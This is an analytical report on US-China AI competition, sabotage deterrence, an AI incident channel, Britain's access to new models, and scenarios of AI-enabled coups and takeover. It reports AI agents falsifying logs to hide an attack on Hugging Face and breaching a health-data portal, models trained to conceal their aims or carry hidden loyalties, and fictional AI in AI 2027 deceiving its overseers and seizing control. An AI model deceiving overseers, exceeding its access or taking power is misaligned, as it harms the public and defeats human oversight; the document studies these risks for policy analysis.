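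Abiri's evidence on how rules affect competitiveness comes mainly from environmental law, where studies have generally found small effects. Environmental rules cover products such as cars, which take years to develop, so these studies are weak evidence about AI, where the best model changes every few months. China's experience with AI rules is more relevant. China has required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023, largely to control political content, and its developers have still narrowed the gap with US developers.

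Abiri's third objection is that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. But his own evidence on how fast AI spreads suggests that one country's laws may give only temporary protection. If an American law delays a model that can help design a pathogen, a foreign model may soon offer the same help. His reasoning better supports rules that protect people whoever built the model, such as his example of requiring DNA manufacturers to screen their orders.

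### Preventive attack

A country that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might attack first, which is the most dangerous form of the commitment problem. Besides the threat to missile submarines, some analysts fear that advanced AI could stop all of a country's missiles. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even those aided by superintelligence. Others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

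A country's AI capabilities are harder to measure than its missile stockpile, so rival governments might each overestimate their own strength and enter a confrontation expecting to win, or enter one without knowing that the other side had already broken into their computers.

Neither country seems likely to start a war over AI. Most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons, so a government would be taking an enormous risk to stop something that looked like ordinary commercial research. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

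Taiwan makes the problem worse, because its factories produce many of the world's most advanced chips and China claims the island as its territory. Triolo fears that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to a decisive AI breakthrough using chips made there. China has other reasons for wanting Taiwan, so AI would add to an existing danger. Export controls might increase that danger, because if China were already cut off from the chips, it would lose less if a war destroyed the factories.

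### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists think the fear of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that could achieve it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival and using covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres.

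The paper predicts that each side will hold back because it knows the other can stop it. Otherwise, it warns in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, officials who cannot bear to lose might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI.

Critics doubt that a state would know when to carry out the threat. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that the use of nuclear weapons is unmistakable, while a bid for superintelligence could look like any other large training run. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets and employ many people whom foreign spies could target.

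Spies would probably learn a good deal but could still misread it. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate only roughly how much the company's progress had sped up. Many of the spies' alarms are also likely to be false when real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a bid, and that spies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over a century, they would correctly report a bid in about four or five years and wrongly report one in nine or ten, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

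There is also disagreement about when a state should act against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most concerned about AI that improves itself with little human involvement. But companies are handing over research to AI gradually, so there is no clear point at which the change happens. A state that waits for clear evidence may find its rival already too far ahead to stop, while one that acts earlier may attack a project that was never a bid for dominance. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs changes before it can meet the conditions for deterrence.

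The proposed answer is that rivals can make the line clearer by talking to each other, and that some vagueness is useful because a cautious government will stay well back from a line whose exact position it doesn't know. The vagueness helps if both governments are cautious, but a government that thinks its rival is bluffing may take it as permission to continue.

An attack might also start a war without stopping the project. Cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and a company can keep copies of its model elsewhere. To limit escalation, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states agree in advance which responses are milder and which are more serious, and that they build data centres away from cities. It also argues that rejecting its strategy would not remove the danger, because a frightened state would be tempted to sabotage its rival anyway.

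The best argument that the threat of sabotage could deter an AI race is that states would be tempted to attack rivals' projects, since they already hack each other. But that temptation does not by itself prevent a race. Deterrence also requires a state to believe that it will be left alone if it holds back. A government that expects sabotage whatever it does has a strong reason to hurry and to hide its work.

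### A channel for AI incidents

AI agents that escape from tests could make this kind of standoff more dangerous, because the victim may think a foreign government has attacked it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that OpenAI's agents falsified logs to hide their attack on Hugging Face, and that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health-data portal. If the second victim had been a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government would have had to decide quickly whether to believe it was an accident.

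The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China used them partly to object to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to a Chinese radio report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. That November, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue". It also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) points out that it also did not define which incidents would justify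 using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

China confirmed both the dialogue and the channel the next day but did not adopt the new name. Its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that on 28 September a ministry spokesman called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. The disagreement about the United Nations matters much more than the one about the name. Trump had dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme" that same week.

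Trump also played down the agreement. He said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later vowed never to "stifle" AI. These statements were consistent with the agreement, since warning a rival about an accident doesn't require anyone to slow down. But they gave Beijing and American companies reason not to expect the dialogue to produce limits.

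The White House had said the next exchange would take place by November. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue.

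Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but press accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. The November deadline was therefore met only if the leaders' conversation counts. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that a new trade board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

The two sides again described the result differently. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said no "major military operation" should begin without a human being, which would leave many smaller decisions to machines. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*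 (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, which neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's supports.

### What factions at home allow

An incident channel between the United States and China depends on domestic reporting rules that the United States has not settled. The US government cannot promise to tell China about accidents that American companies don't have to report. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to warn each other. In November, Trump's task force was still discussing national reporting standards and had not proposed a law.

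The governments will also find it hard to agree on a threshold for warnings. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold would reveal more about each country's models and their weaknesses, so officials who worry about secrecy will prefer a high one.

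Foreign talks could still strengthen the officials who want companies to report more. These officials could argue that the United States needs a reporting law to keep its side of the agreement, much as the minorities at the Bonn summit used foreign demands to win arguments at home.

The November chip restrictions took effect on the day that Trump met Xi. Beijing believed that newly exposed divisions in Trump's administration had produced them, according to Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits. Asked about the divisions before he left for China, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". Bessent led the American side of the AI dialogue and had criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict exports, so he evidently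 saw no conflict between limiting China's access to chips and talking to it about accidents.

Beijing sees access to chips and cooperation on AI safety as closely connected, as its complaint in Geneva shows. If Beijing insisted on better chips in return for cooperation on safety, Washington could not get the deal approved at home as long as Bessent and critics in Congress could block it. Keeping chips out of the dialogue makes a modest agreement possible but leaves China with less to gain from a larger one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

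Garcia Herrero thinks China should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. This may get China better terms in the short run, but an agreement that depends on particular officials can end when they leave. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, and Trump has two years left in office.

### Britain's access to new models

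The United States has also restricted its allies' access to new AI models. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them before release, until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Other news reports in September 2026 went further than Politico's original report, suggesting that Washington had stopped the companies from sharing new models with the institute at all.

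The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and claimed that this was its policy for every new frontier model. The companies had no legal duty to comply, but after the export controls Anthropic had faced in June, neither could safely assume that refusing would have no consequences.

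Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that the model was available only to certain American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to give foreign partners access as soon as possible, according to the Greek news site Enikos. However, the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it could still test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps".

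How much harm the request does depends on when the company releases its model. The American review can take up to 30 days. If the company releases the model as soon as the review ends, the British testers will see it no earlier than the public does. If the company waits another month, the testers can do much the same work as before. Britain cannot require a company to wait, because companies submit their models voluntarily.

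The US government has a reasonable argument for testing models before Britain does, because a model that can find flaws in software could expose American systems. But British testers may notice dangers that the Americans missed, and they do not answer to the US president. American officials who wanted a model released quickly could delay the British tests until the results came too late to affect the release decision.

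The request also weakened Britain's diplomatic position. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week, presenting his country as an "honest broker" and the institute as a leader in AI safety. His offer won't be convincing without access to American models. Triolo had warned in 2025 that closer cooperation between American developers and their government would leave allies unable to judge how far AI had advanced. American controls had already drawn Japan and the Netherlands into the chip dispute against their wishes. The breach in Australia shows why allies want to test the models themselves, since an American company's agent can break into their systems even if their officials have not been allowed to examine it.

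## Scenarios of factions seizing or splitting control of advanced AI

While the US government reviews a new model, a few officials and company employees can use capabilities that British testers and the public cannot. This advantage currently lasts weeks or months. Some researchers fear that it will grow until a small group inside a company or a government could use it to take over a country. Nobody has done this, so the concern is based on arguments, written scenarios and games. A scenario can show how a takeover could happen and where someone might stop it, but it is not evidence that a takeover is likely.

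### Power without many people's cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, for example, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line obeyed, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency.

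A leader with AI that could do these people's jobs would no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, planning and persuasion, which is well beyond the systems of 2026. They worry about gradual coups as well as sudden ones. In a gradual coup, an elected leader removes the checks on their power one at a time.

Such AI would also be plentiful. One estimate is that the largest AI company will have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI that used computing as efficiently as a brain does. This calculation does not show whether AI of that quality will exist by then.

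"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three conditions that would make a coup easier. One is AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders and carries out orders a person might refuse. This could happen without any plot. A company might train AI engineers to follow every legal instruction because further ethical limits would slow the work. An army might train robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. A commander-in-chief has the right to give orders, so it is hard to specify in advance exactly when AI should refuse them, especially in a constitutional crisis when the authorities disagree about what is legal.

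An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the ministry or army that used it while working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims, though the deception was basic and easy to discover. At present, a chief executive would need many skilled people to build a hidden loyalty into an important model, and one of them might reveal it. If AI did the engineering, fewer people would be able to notice.

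The remaining condition is exclusive access to the most capable models. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted version to work faster, and a head of state could demand one on grounds of national security. They would then have better advice and tools than anyone trying to check their power. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties safer for plotters to use, because outside auditors would lack AI good enough to detect those loyalties.

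### How many people AI would have to replace

Plotters would need AI to replace only the people whose refusal would make their attempt fail. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to bring back Sam Altman by threatening to leave. If AI had been doing most of the research, the directors could have let them go. Automation would therefore strengthen whoever controlled the AI, whether a conscientious board or an ambitious chief executive. But a board would also lose a source of warnings if AI replaced employees, since much of the evidence against Altman came from a senior manager who had worked with him.

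The studies by METR and Epoch AI suggested that companies still needed their staff in 2026. Robots are further from replacing soldiers than AI is from replacing those staff. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but lower costs would be of little use to plotters until robots can do a soldier's job.

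The argument is therefore mainly about the future, though parts of it could apply sooner. For example, a government that uses AI to watch its opponents with fewer analysts needs fewer people to agree to the surveillance.

Plotters who replaced their human followers with AI would have to trust systems that hardly anyone else was checking. Davidson and colleagues accept that if the AI secretly had its own goals, the coup might succeed but the AI might then take power from the plotters. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but not one who believed reassuring test results.

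### Whether rivals would have comparable AI

If several companies and public bodies had similar AI, they could help each other detect and resist an attempt by any one of them to seize control. Davidson and colleagues think the risk would still be serious, but much lower than with a single leading project.

They expect the number of leading projects to shrink, partly because the cost of developing a frontier model has been growing by 2.5 times a year. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of three a year. If these rates continued and computing prices stayed the same, matching a frontier model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years, but a new frontier model would cost more than $6 billion. Smaller developers could therefore keep improving their models and still be unable to afford a frontier one.

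The gap could widen further once AI does all AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would then produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. At that pace, nine times the recent rate, a one-month lead would be worth nine months of ordinary progress. The rival would still reach the same point a month later, unless the leader bought up the chips, persuaded the government to restrict the rival or sabotaged its work. A short lead is therefore dangerous mainly if someone can prolong it or exploit it before the rival catches up.

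The paper also gives reasons to expect more competitors, including theft of models and rising profits. One dataset of the most expensive models contains only four developers between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty afterwards. The paper treats these reasons as weaker than those for expecting fewer competitors. Since it was written in April 2025, the lead among public models has continued to change hands, which counts somewhat against that judgement. But public models are little evidence of what companies keep private, and a government could merge its country's projects regardless of market conditions.

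### Safeguards and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues want companies to write rules under which AI follows the law and refuses to help anyone seize power. Several independent groups would test whether the models obeyed, and auditors would look for hidden loyalties. Security measures would have to restrain senior executives as well as junior staff. Companies would also share information and access with independent bodies, so that no small group had the best AI to itself.

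The main recommendations for governments are to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Legislatures as well as ministries would employ people who understand the technology.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over two contract terms shows how weak a written rule can be. Davidson and colleagues prefer terms that the technology enforces, because a leader acting alone cannot remove them. The Pentagon would presumably object even more to a technical block than it did to a contract clause.

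The Pentagon has since moved to several suppliers, as the paper recommends, but its aim was to stop depending on any one of them. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to gain control of the military through a hidden loyalty, but easier for a defence secretary to replace a company that refuses an improper request. The measure therefore protects against companies better than against the government.

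Proponents of these safeguards concede that a powerful leader could remove many of them. They hope for broad agreement now, while nobody knows who will be able to seize power, because even powerful people have reason to want protection from each other. This is a good argument for rivals of similar strength, but it will not persuade someone who already expects to win.

### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

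*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of a struggle for control of advanced AI. It follows the fictional company OpenBrain, which leads the American industry, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By June 2027 AI does most of OpenBrain's research, and removing all the human researchers would only halve its pace. New security rules have also led the company to sideline or dismiss staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers.

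In the scenario, the press publishes a leaked memo in October 2027 warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The government then amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. Its decision to back down is not entirely convincing, since by then the staff can barely follow what the AI is doing and the company could probably manage without most of them.

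The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Safety researchers want to stop, while other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training while work continues at almost full speed. The story then splits into two endings.

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and the US government uses the company's AI throughout the military and in policymaking. The AI deceives the people who rely on it and eventually kills everyone, so no human faction keeps control.

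In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which has the same starting point, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so one member switching sides would have tied the vote. OpenBrain eventually shuts down Agent-4 and builds a model whose reasoning people can read, but OpenBrain's lead shrinks. To protect that lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders agree because they get places in the merged project. The committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

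Some members begin to fantasise about taking over, and the notes to *AI 2027* imagine how they might justify it to themselves. An executive and the president face a commitment problem in which the executive thinks he must act before the president makes the AI loyal to himself personally, and the president thinks he must act before the unelected executive does the same.

The committee responds with rules that work as guarantees. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's written principles, and the committee's orders override those of individual project leaders. All members can read the records of how the others use the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it how to defeat a colleague.

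These rules do more to protect committee members from one another than to protect the public from the committee. In the 2028 presidential election, the committee gives both main parties the same access to the AI, although few of its members support the opposition candidate. Some members support equal access on principle, and others fear that a colleague would expose them if they opposed it.

*AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power. A divided committee might let Congress take control, or members who wanted to keep power might remove their opponents and hold it indefinitely. Its shorter summary labels this ending "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" but says that the committee mostly uses its power well. People keep control of the most powerful AI in the slowdown ending but not in the race ending, and neither clearly puts elected legislators in charge.

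### What the authors have since revised

The scenario was meant to predict events accurately, not to recommend them. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In November 2025, the authors clarified in a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI able to do most human mental work, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

The original story puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the AI Futures blog, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. With rivals this close behind, a committee inside OpenBrain would control much less of the most advanced AI.

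A few details of *AI 2027* resemble later events. In the story, Britain's testers do not see OpenBrain's internal models, and in 2026 the real testers lost early access to some of Anthropic's. The US government also threatened a company with the Defense Production Act, though it wanted to remove restrictions on a model, not to merge companies as in the story. These partial matches are weak evidence for the rest of the scenario. If a scenario depends on ten successive events, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening.

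### Playing out the race in *Intelligence Rising*

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the future of AI in which teams represent governments and leading technology companies. The teams decide what to develop and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences. In 2024, some of the facilitators published what they learned from 43 games over four years.

Races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable, and companies and governments struggled to reconcile their interests. Players often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Disruptions to chip supplies slowed AI without stopping it and added to the instability. Companies kept building the next generation of AI while governments and the public were still dealing with the effects of the last.

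In the games, power usually became concentrated because frontier models need so much computing, but there tended to be several winners, in blocs divided along national lines. This modestly supports the view that rivals will have comparable AI. It may also reflect the games' design, since starting with several strong teams makes a single winner less likely.

The players and rules limit what anyone can infer from the results. Players are often already interested in AI, and losing does not expose them to real consequences such as bankruptcy or war. The rules also assume that very powerful AI is achievable, so the games cannot test whether it is. The 43 games are not independent observations, because some facilitators ran more than one and could steer different groups towards similar endings. The exercises behind *AI 2027* probably have many of the same limits. A better test would randomly assign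 players to versions of the game that differed in one rule, such as whether teams could see how far ahead their rivals were.

### One project or several

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the best-known arguments for a single American project to build superintelligence. He thought the government would have to take charge because start-ups could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies and private executives should not command something so powerful. A merged project could also pool researchers and chips, and no domestic competitor would press it to skip tests.

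Merging projects would also reduce the number of developers who could make a fatal mistake. In the earlier example, five developers each had a 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous model, so the chance that at least one of them would do so was 41%. A single project would have to be about four times as error-prone as each of them to be equally dangerous. That could happen if nobody outside the merged project can spot its mistakes.

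A single national project ends only the domestic race. In *AI 2027*, the merger leaves OpenBrain with five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and China considers going to war to obtain a mutual slowdown. An international project could also end the race between countries. Supporters often compare the idea to CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together, or to Intelsat, a satellite organisation that many countries owned jointly under American leadership. But anyone who seized control of such a project would have no comparable rival outside it.

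Davidson and colleagues make the best case for having several AI projects instead of one. If one project is far ahead, no outside body has the expertise to audit its AI. If the army and the ministries all depend on that AI, a hidden loyalty in it could affect them all. Several independent projects come closer to Madison's idea of interests that check each other. Davidson and colleagues would therefore avoid a central project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks.

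Having more projects also means more people are in a position to try to seize power. Suppose the leader of a single project has a 5% chance of making an attempt, and an attempt has a 50% chance of success. The chance of a successful coup is then 2.5%. With five independent projects whose leaders are each as likely to try, the total risk is lower only if competition cuts the success rate of each attempt below about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that having several projects is safer only if the others can stop the one that tries.

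| Arrangement | Effect on the race | Danger of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Several projects without limits | Companies and countries race | More people could try, but rivals may stop them |
| One national project | Ends the race at home but not abroad | Whoever captures it has no domestic equal |
| One international project | Ends the race among its members | Whoever captures it may have no equal anywhere |
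| Several projects under a verified speed limit | Slows the race while the agreement lasts | Rivals remain strong enough to check each other |

### Trying to get both benefits

One way to secure both benefits is to build a single project and divide power inside it. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing its decisions and its best AI among several bodies and making its work more transparent. The shared records in *AI 2027* are an example of this transparency, though only committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can read them. If courts and legislators from several parties could read them too, the members would find it harder to join forces against the public.

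The *AI 2027* team now favours several AI projects under a common limit. Rodriguez and Cox summarise its new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people learn to control AI, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under such a deal.

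Slower AI research would make a lead less valuable. A one-month lead equals nine months of ordinary progress when research runs at nine times its normal speed, but only one month at normal speed. With less to gain from a lead, developers would have less reason to race, and a faction that captured one project would have a smaller advantage over rival projects.

The difficulty is checking compliance. The most reliable method *AI 2027* describes is for inspectors to confirm that chips are switched off, but that would be extremely expensive. Another is for each country to register its advanced chips with the other and fit them with tamper-resistant devices that report how the chips are being used. A secret data centre with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at about 5% of the former speed. That might not matter for a year, but over a decade it would favour the country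 that was better at hiding chips.

Even counting the chips would be hard, as the inquiries into smuggled Nvidia chips showed. Without inspections that both sides trusted, each might resort to threatening to sabotage the other's projects. In *AI 2027*, the two governments already have much of the technology to verify a deal by December 2027, but at first they fail to agree, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither believes the inspections would catch the other cheating.
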